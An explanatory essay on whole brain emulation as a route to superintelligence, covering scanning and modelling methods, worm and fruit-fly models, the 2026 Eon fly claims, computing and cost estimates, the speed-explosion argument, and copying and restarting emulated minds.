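# Whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence, and how human the resulting minds would be

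## What whole brain emulation is and how far it has come

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve the brain of a "source person", scan it finely enough to show individual synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), rebuild the network in software and run it. Many writers call the running model an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an em. Nobody has emulated the whole brain of a human or any other mammal.

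The idea circulated in science fiction long before anyone planned it in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published an early technical plan, *Whole Brain Emulation*, a "roadmap" that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The participants worked on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, and they kept ethics and personal identity off the agenda. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same subject in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation.

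### Why emulation bears on superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the roadmap's second author, later defined superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large system of minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better, roughly as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee.

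Some of these forms would be easier to reach through emulation than others. Faster hardware could turn an emulated physicist into a speed superintelligence without anyone understanding how she thinks, and ten thousand copies of her would go some way towards a collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence would be harder, because it requires redesigning a brain whose workings are still largely unknown.

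Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, divides the possible advantages more finely, into four groups. The hardware advantages are faster serial processing and more parallel processing. Self-improvement includes better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to a mind's own motivations. Cooperation covers copying, perfect cooperation among minds with the same aims, richer communication, and the transfer of skills between minds. The fourth group is human handicaps that a digital mind might lack: limited computation and faulty rules of thumb, human-centred biases, and reasoning distorted by social motives. An emulation would start with the advantages of hardware and copying, but it would also inherit the brain's handicaps.

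Only some of these advantages would leave a person much as she was. Human-likeness is the extent to which a mind's motives, feelings and ways of reasoning stay within the range found among humans. A faithful emulation would start out as human-like as the person it was copied from, but rewriting its motivation system could take it outside that range within hours.

### Emulation, simulation and machine AI

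Sandberg and Bostrom borrow "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator runs old software by reproducing the low-level operations of the old machine. A simulation matches a system's outward results, and an emulation also matches their internal causes at a chosen level of description.

They give a formal version. Suppose a system's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under inputs I, and produces outputs O:

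x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, when both start from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the other's. It emulates the other if both change state by the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Probably no model of a brain could strictly meet these definitions, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and chaotic systems that start in slightly different states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation would then do something that the original brain might well have done.

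Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the author's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that it had none. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

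The diary model is an example of machine AI, which people build or train without copying a brain. Neuromorphic AI falls between machine AI and emulation, because its designers borrow principles or parts from the brain but don't reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results on the way to emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI.

The plan rests on the hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding it. Engineers would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, and in principle they might still not know after the emulation was running. If the hypothesis is right, emulation could produce human intelligence without a theory of intelligence, but the engineers would have little idea how to improve what they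 had copied.

### From living tissue to a running model

The work ideally starts while the brain is alive. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how each one behaves, so Zanichelli and colleagues make recording neural activity the first step. Modellers can use some recordings to help set the model's parameters and others to test it.

Scanning comes next and destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its errors, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows individual synapses.

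The emulation must then specify how each cell and synapse behaves. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines this, such as which transmitter a synapse releases or which receptors and ion channels the receiving cell has. Expansion microscopy may provide some of this information. It swells the tissue with a polymer, up to twentyfold, so that light microscopes can resolve fine structure, and it preserves the labels that identify proteins.

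With those properties in hand, or estimated, the modeller picks equations for the neurons. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single point with a voltage V that inputs push up or down and that leaks back towards a resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V crosses a threshold, the cell fires, signals to its neighbours and resets. Hodgkin–Huxley models track the ion channels that produce the spike, and multi-compartment models split each neuron into segments with their own voltages. More detailed models have more quantities that researchers must measure or guess.

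Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic. Light, sound and hormones have to reach the right neurons as signals, and motor neuron activity has to become movement or speech. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour with the original's and its activity with the recordings they held back, and use any mismatch to decide what to measure next.

### Firing dynamics and update rules

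The local rules in Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis cover two processes with very different timescales. Firing dynamics are the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds. Update rules are the rules by which synapses and neurons change with experience over minutes to years, and learning and lasting memory depend on them. If v stands for the momentary activity of the network and w for the strengths of its connections, then

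v(t+1) = F(v(t), w(t), input)  (firing dynamics)

w(t+1) = G(w(t), v(t))  (update rules)

One well-studied part of G is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In the textbook version, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Brains also grow new connections and prune old ones.

A model with fixed synapses leaves out G and keeps w at its scanned value. It might still hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds, because ongoing activity is enough for that, and it might recall anything the source person had learned before the scan. But once the activity dies away, it keeps no trace of what happened and responds to the same input as it did before. It could not learn new motor skills, as many patients with severe amnesia still can.

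Update rules are also harder to get right. A single scan records the strength of the synapses at one moment and gives only indirect evidence of how they would have changed. Errors in the firing dynamics should appear within seconds of switching the model on, but errors in the update rules might take months to show, as the emulation slowly changed from the source person into someone else.

Researchers disagree on whether a model must include plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, to count as an emulation. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, defines a "minimal brain emulation" that must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least point-like neurons and the timescale of spiking. The definition doesn't require plasticity, though the report grades models on it separately. Maximilian Schons, a co-author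 of the report, sets a stricter standard in his Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*. He argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and some cells other than neurons, and adds that no existing model has all the parts on his list. His standard is the relevant one for superintelligence, because a mind that can't learn can't do research for long, however fast it runs.

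### Levels of success in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of goals, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined in a map of one brain's components |
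| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A model with a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a particular human role, such as a job |
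| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the source person |

A level 4 human emulation would have a human mind, but not any particular person's. Level 5 would reproduce a specific individual's mind, so any plan to scan people of known good character depends on reaching it. Level 6a is the most practical test of the top three, because an employer could apply it without settling any philosophical questions. Muehlhauser adopted 6a in a 2014 interview with the neuroscientist Randal Koene, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, to set aside questions of consciousness.

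### The shortage of data

Computers have improved a great deal since 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the scarcity of data is now a more fundamental limit than computing power. Recording has also improved, by about a hundredfold counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate. Yet no laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts have recorded about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, typically at rates too slow to detect individual spikes. The record in mice is around a million neurons, or about one percent of the brain.

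Mapping has moved faster. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Dead tissue can be scanned for as long as necessary, whereas a living brain physically limits what anyone can record. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of large brains to arrive well ahead of matching recordings. Researchers will then have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

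The worm shows how serious the gap is. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in its current version signals pass only from the nervous system to the body. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, signals also pass from the body back to the nervous system. They modelled 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connected them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm follows a chemical gradient in a realistic zigzag. However, Zhao's team could check only five representative neurons against electrical recordings, and they tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of living worms.

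A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues suggests that such models miss some of the ways neurons communicate. They used light to activate neurons in living worms while watching the others respond, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release signaling molecules outside their synapses. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, an important class of these molecules.

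Models that don't reproduce the brain's mechanisms also require a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks directly on recordings from 284 worms, so their models are simulations in the strict sense. The networks could predict roughly 20 steps of activity, at about 0.7 seconds per step. If their scaling trend holds, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

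### The fruit fly and the claim of an upload

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole adult brain researchers have modeled from its actual wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in *Nature* in 2024. It has around 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million connections. Software inferred from microscope images which connections excite and which inhibit. The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, let activity spread through the network, and compared the cells that fired with those known to matter for feeding in real flies. They ran a similar test for grooming.

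Futurism reported that the model was 95 percent accurate for motor behaviour, while other press reports said 91 percent. The model was predicting whether stimulating certain taste or touch neurons in particular circuits would activate the right cells downstream, including the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. A high score is impressive for a model with so little biology in it beyond the wiring. But the score doesn't measure how much of a fly's overall behaviour the model reproduces, and the test did not cover a fly's ability to learn.

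In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined this brain model to a virtual body. A video of the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* relayed the company's description. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, says Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

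Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes far more modest claims. The team combined published parts. The brain model and the body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body; Eon read commands such as "turn" or "go faster" from only a handful. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, moved the legs. Simulated vision fed into the brain model but had little influence on behaviour. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. They concede that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

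Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company against using the word without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the complaint. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises more specific doubts about whether the model showed known signatures of working memory, such as the moving bump of activity a fly uses to track its heading, and how the brain steered the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

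Researchers at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They put a model based on the worm's connectome in charge of a fly's body and used trial and error to train the networks connecting the two until the body walked well. Since no worm brain contains a program for six legs, the training must have supplied much of the skill. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is working as a brain would. The experiment has its own weaknesses. Eon had disclosed so little at first that the Washington team had to guess at a comparable design, and one peer reviewer asked them to swap in a randomly wired network to test whether the worm's wiring mattered. Another pointed out that worm circuits generate rhythms, which can help produce walking.

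Even so, the objection also applies to human emulations. One with trained components at its edges might talk and behave convincingly while its inner workings differed from the source person's. Tests of its behavior would then be a poor guide to how it would act in untested situations. On the roadmap's scale, the fly models have a brain database and some of the activity that level 3 requires, but they cannot reach a higher level without the ability to learn.

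### Mouse and human brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and modellers have emulated only regions of its brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 cells. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain measures one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it.

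News reports describe larger simulations. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of brain time on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Another team, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cortex has. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told *New Scientist* that researchers can simulate something as big as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself (repeated in Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

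Stanford University announced a different kind of project on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or some 140 hours each, over five years. Private donors are paying, and Stanford would not disclose how much. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) explains that the team will combine two scanners. A powerful MRI machine locates activity well but times it poorly, while a wearable helmet senses the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond but locates them poorly. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford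 Digital Brain Project* (2026). By mid-November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers.

Doctors might use such a model to predict which intervention would move a diseased brain towards health. It would still be a simulation, because neither scanner can resolve single neurons, let alone synapses. The name "digital twin" also overstates what it is. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, whose review is covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves the term for a model that represents one specific person and keeps changing as new measurements of that person's brain arrive. Zhang and colleagues conclude, much as Zanichelli's group does, that measurement limits such models more than computing power does.

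### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons was initially sceptical. Estimates published by the Wellcome Trust in 2023 put the cost of mapping a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, with the work taking up to 17 years. He now thinks it would take about $100 million and five years, because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool released in 2025 that automates much of the proofreading.

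At $100 million for 70 million neurons, the map would cost about $1.40 per neuron, roughly one-seventieth of what the recent zebrafish projects paid. At the same rate, mapping the wiring of a human brain would cost around $120 billion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The $100 million also covers only the map. Recording the animal's activity, measuring the properties of its cells, building the model and running it on computers would all cost extra.

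Schons expects the first emulations of simple organisms, such as flies and fish larvae, within years. He thinks people reading his essay today could well see the first emulated human brain in their lifetimes, probably some decades from now.

Schons has an interest in the field's prospects, since his company coordinated the 2025 report and administered its funds. Shiu, a co-author of that report and the lead author of the fly model, holds equity in Eon. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but few people outside this small community have produced any to compare them with. The estimates of mapping costs at least extrapolate from a measured trend. The estimated date for a human emulation also depends on a method for inferring what neurons do from how they look, which biologists still lack for the worm, forty years after mapping its wiring.

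## How fast an emulation could think and what it would cost

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second. Processors switch billions of times a second and exchange signals at close to the speed of light. An emulation need not keep the pace of the original tissue. The model advances in small steps, commonly 0.1 milliseconds of brain time each, and its speed depends only on how quickly the computer finishes a step:

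speed = brain time per step / computing time per step

If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, a computer that takes 0.1 milliseconds per step runs the emulation at human speed. A computer ten times as fast gives the emulation ten days of experience for every calendar day.

Earlier writers expected this ratio to become very large. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It also discusses a millionfold speedup. Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expected a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human. A brain has 86 billion neurons working at once, and a chip that has to simulate several million of them loses most of its speed advantage over a single neuron. The difference in clock speeds makes such speedups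 look natural because it compares one neuron with one processor.

### Arithmetic, memory and waiting

Nobody knows how much computing power, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), an emulation would need, because it is unclear how much biological detail the emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. According to Sotala, the roadmap gave 10^18 to 10^25 as the most likely range and forecast that a million dollars would buy that much computing power between 2019 and 2044. The early end of that forecast was far too optimistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and machines of its class typically cost around $600 million.

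Even so, arithmetic is now less of an obstacle than moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues note that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the capacity of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Brain simulations do little arithmetic on each piece of data, so their processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

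In what appears to be the largest run so far, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only about 1 percent of those nodes' theoretical peak. Sending spikes used the network inefficiently because the average message held 357 bytes, and the links approach full efficiency only with packets of several kilobytes.

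Feng's team also saved memory by regenerating synapses whenever a spike had to pass through them, instead of storing them all. This worked because software had generated the detailed wiring by rule, from brain scans far too coarse to show a synapse. An emulation of a particular person probably couldn't do the same, at least for the synapses that hold her memories. No short rule would reproduce those synapses, so the computer would have to store them.

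The processors must also stay synchronized. A spike on one chip may affect a neuron on another moments later, so no chip can run far ahead. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Each processor works independently for an interval equal to the shortest synaptic delay in the network, and then all of them exchange spikes before any can continue.

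Because of such waits, adding processors brings diminishing returns. Amdahl's law gives the basic pattern. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a computation can run in parallel (f = 0.95) on 1,000 processors (n = 1,000), the serial part still takes 0.05 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.95/1,000, or 0.00095. The total is 0.05095, a speedup of about 19.6. A million processors would raise the speedup only to just under 20.

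The law overestimates the speedup from adding processors because it leaves out the time they spend communicating. When Schöfmann's team doubled their hardware from four chips to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6. Sotala mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's more hopeful point that people often use extra processors to solve a larger problem rather than the same one sooner. More hardware might therefore give an emulation more biological detail, or something like a larger working memory, even when it could no longer make the emulation faster.

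### Measured speeds

No human-scale brain simulation in the published measurements that Zanichelli and colleagues collected ran at close to real-time speed. The fastest simulations are of tiny pieces of cortex.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, Yamazaki's team (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 578 times slower than real time |
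| Human-scale brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Patch of cortex, Schöfmann and colleagues | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster |

At Fudan's speeds, simulating five minutes of brain activity takes between five and ten hours. It takes longer when the neurons fire more often, because more spikes mean more messages.

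The Graphcore record depends on memory built into the chip beside each processing core. This memory is very fast but small, so the network needed at least four chips. If a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, storing them at the same density would take more than two million chips, and the traffic between them would reduce the speed considerably. The network also used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its updates never changed the strength of a synapse, so it could not learn. Researchers in the field hope for a hundredfold speedup, partly because they want to observe learning over simulated days.

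In the same experiment, delivering one spike to one synapse used about 13 billionths of a joule. At that rate, if neurons fire once a second on average, emulating a brain with 170 trillion synapses at human speed would take about 2.2 megawatts, compared with roughly 20 watts for a biological brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each hour of the emulation's experience would cost about $220. This rough estimate assumes that a network with more than half a million times as many synapses as the one tested would be just as efficient, which is doubtful.

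### A 2026 estimate for a human emulation

A memo on the forum LessWrong gives one of the few detailed public estimates of running costs. Its author, djbinder, says the ideas are their own but used Claude, Anthropic's language model, extensively for the calculations and writing. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the hardware accounting, so the figures need checking.

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, starts from a model in Zanichelli's report. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses show short-term changes in strength but no lasting ones. Updating everything 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98 percent of it for synapses. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the total.

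Most of that work is wasted, because a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second and little happens at its synapses in between. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates in one step how far its state has decayed since the last one. Together with lower-precision arithmetic, this reduces the requirement to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Around 5,000 Nvidia H100s, standard AI processors released in 2022, could supply it.

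The computer still has to store every synapse, active or not. That takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Memory therefore determines the number of chips needed, which djbinder estimates at 10,000 to 40,000, with 20,000 as the central figure.

The memo's starting figures match those in its source, the web edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human-scale model without long-term learning. The memo is stricter than the report on two other points, and seems to be right. First, the report compares the human brain with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by xAI, using a peak speed of over 10^20 FLOP/s. The chips reach that speed only with circuits designed for multiplying dense matrices, which sparse brain networks can't use. Second, the report predicts that event-driven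 programs will reduce computation by "several orders of magnitude" even with detailed neurons. But such a program must still update the neurons at every step, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s on djbinder's breakdown and limits the reduction to about 46-fold.

The central estimate of 20,000 chips is less certain because it assumes that weak synapses are deleted, which cuts the memory needed from 3.5 petabytes to about 2. The main text presents this deletion as a possible further saving, but the appendix already includes it in the central estimate. Without it, the emulation would fill about 44,000 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Nobody has tested how deleting weak synapses affects a detailed brain model. An emulation on 20,000 chips would have lost many of the source person's weakest connections, and possibly some of her memories or habits with them, so a cautious operator would budget for 40,000.

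### Why five times human speed

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds per step to update them. At human speed, a step can take 100 microseconds. At five times human speed it can take 20, which leaves some time for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed it can take only 10, less than the neurons' arithmetic alone needs, which is why djbinder puts the ceiling at about five times human speed.

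That ceiling applies to one size of machine. With ten times as many chips, the neurons' arithmetic would take about 1.1 microseconds, and if everything else took 3 microseconds, the emulation could run about 24 times faster than a human. It would cost ten times as much per hour of real time but only about twice as much per hour of experience, which a rich enough owner might pay.

Communication is a harder limit. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network, so djbinder concludes that adding chips could not make such speeds possible. That conclusion is too strong, because most spikes don't have to arrive by the next step. In CerebroSim the average delay was about 76 steps, and Feng and colleagues use the slack to send messages early. If engineers placed neurons with very short delays between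 them on the same chip, messages between distant chips would have more time to arrive.

Hanson's thousandfold speedup would leave 0.1 microseconds per step, enough time for light to travel 30 metres. This would not break any physical limit, particularly in a compact machine, but it would need much better hardware than exists now. Even a speed five times that of a human has only been calculated. The best measured human-scale run in Zanichelli's report was 65 times slower than a brain, with simpler neurons and fewer synapses.

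### The price of an hour's thought

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 costs about $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, the emulation would experience five hours in that time, so each subjective hour would cost $8,000 and a working year of 2,000 subjective hours would cost $16 million. djbinder puts the cost of a senior professional at $200 an hour. The emulation would cost 40 times as much at its top speed and 200 times as much at human speed. Machine AI might do the same work for far less than the emulation at either speed.

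Chip supply would also be tight. The memo uses the *AI 2027* forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. Together, they could run 2,000 emulations.

These are today's prices, and djbinder doesn't expect human emulations before the mid-2040s unless advanced AI makes them possible sooner. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has about 540 times the memory of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. If memory per dollar improved that much over the next two decades, the price of a subjective hour would fall from $8,000 to about $15. The actual price would probably be higher, because some of the past growth in memory came from bigger budgets and the trend may not last. Still, today's high running costs are a much weaker argument against emulations in 2046 than in 2030.

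Redesigned minds might also need less computing power. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for brain-like competence. The detailed model needs 14,000 times as much before any savings, but a mind that ran on so much less might no longer work the way the source person's brain did.

### The speed explosion

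If emulated engineers can design faster computers and then run on them, each generation of hardware should arrive sooner than the last. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the speed explosion and traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. He quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own experience. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

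2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed could still increase greatly before the process stopped. The argument applies to any digital researchers, emulated or not. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

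The sum works only if everything involved in making a computer speeds up along with the designers. Sotala says the time needed to build the machines could be a bottleneck. Suppose that each generation also takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. (This is optimistic, since a new chip factory takes years to build.) The series becomes 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.75 + …, and its total is no longer limited to four years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about nine years. After that, speed doubles roughly every six months for as long as the engineers keep finding improvements. That would be very fast by historical standards, but it is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in a finite time.

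Experiments slow the process in the same way. Amdahl's law applies here too, with f as the share of a project spent thinking and n as how much faster the researchers think. If 95 percent of the work is thinking and the rest is waiting for a furnace or a test chip, a team that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the project 19.6 times faster. The speedup falls to just under two if half the work is waiting. Fast researchers would also wait longer, in subjective time, for any computer simulations they ran.

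The premise about hardware is weak for emulations in particular. They most need faster communication between chips, and the capacity of those links grows by a factor of 1.4 every two years, so it takes about four years to double. Starting the loop would also be expensive. A hundred emulated chip designers would need two million H100s at djbinder's central estimate, and at five times human speed they would do the thinking of 500 people. The chip industry already employs far more engineers than that. A speed explosion therefore looks plausible only once emulations have become much cheaper, and even then its pace would depend heavily on factories and laboratories.

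### What a faster mind gains

Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year, and the advantage is greatest when decisions are urgent. An emulated scientist running at five times human speed could do a decade of reading and theory in two years. At a thousand times human speed, she could spend about eight hours on a problem that her opponents had half a minute to consider.

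Running an emulation faster would not change its abilities. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a faster mind with no other changes is no more intelligent. Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast human-like mind as a form of superintelligence because of what it could achieve. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters which problems extra time helps solve. Extra years help with writing a long proof or a large program, or learning a new language, but help much less when a solution requires holding more ideas in mind at once than a human brain can manage. They also can't supply facts that nobody has observed yet.

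Running an emulation faster makes faults in the model appear sooner. If an emulation's update rules contained a small error that distorted her personality after six months of experience, the change would show in about five weeks at five times human speed. Testers could run her at high speed to check for such faults before trusting her with anything important. If they skipped the test and she worked at that speed, her colleagues would have less time to notice that she was changing.

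Running an emulation faster alters her mind less than any other way of making her more capable. Her motives, feelings and habits of reasoning would speed up together, and if her simulated body and surroundings kept pace, she might not notice any difference until she dealt with the outside world. At five times human speed, a ten-minute telephone call would feel like 50 minutes. At a thousand times, a one-second pause would feel like almost 17 minutes, and a robot body would feel close to paralysed. Ordinary conversation with biological people would become impractical, and she would have to live mainly among emulations running at her speed. That isolation, and the many subjective years she might spend in it, could change her in ways that the extra speed alone would not.

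## Copying, saving and restoring minds

A computer can save the whole state of an emulation as a snapshot. Loading the same snapshot on two machines produces two people with the same memories, skills and plans, who begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. On the 2026 estimates above, a snapshot of a human emulation would fill 2 to 3.5 petabytes. Storing a snapshot costs far less than running the emulation, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects that emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes.

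Copying would make skills much cheaper. Every human surgeon has to go through medical school, but one emulation could be trained as a surgeon and then copied. If running an emulation cost $15 per subjective hour, which hardware might make possible by the mid-2040s if past trends in computer memory continue, ten working years of training would cost about $300,000, or $300 for each of a thousand copies. An employer could also afford to train a hundred copies of one person by different methods and keep only the best. Hanson therefore expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but very little among workers.

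### Starting again from a rested state

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they spend about a third of their lives asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes that an operator could save an emulation regularly and find the moment when she works best. The operator could then start a copy from that snapshot for each short task, delete the copy when it finishes, and run a fresh one on the same hardware.

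An invented example gives a sense of the gain. Suppose an ordinary emulation works 8 hours in every 24 and averages 60 percent of her peak output, while the restarted copies always work at their peak:

ordinary emulation: 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 peak hours of work per 24 hours of computing

constant restarts: 24 × 1 = 24 peak hours of work per 24 hours of computing

The restarts give five times as much work for the same amount of computing, but each new copy knows nothing about the task and has to read up on it. If she lasts an hour and spends 15 minutes reading up, the gain falls to 3.75 times, and if she needs 48 minutes, there is no gain.

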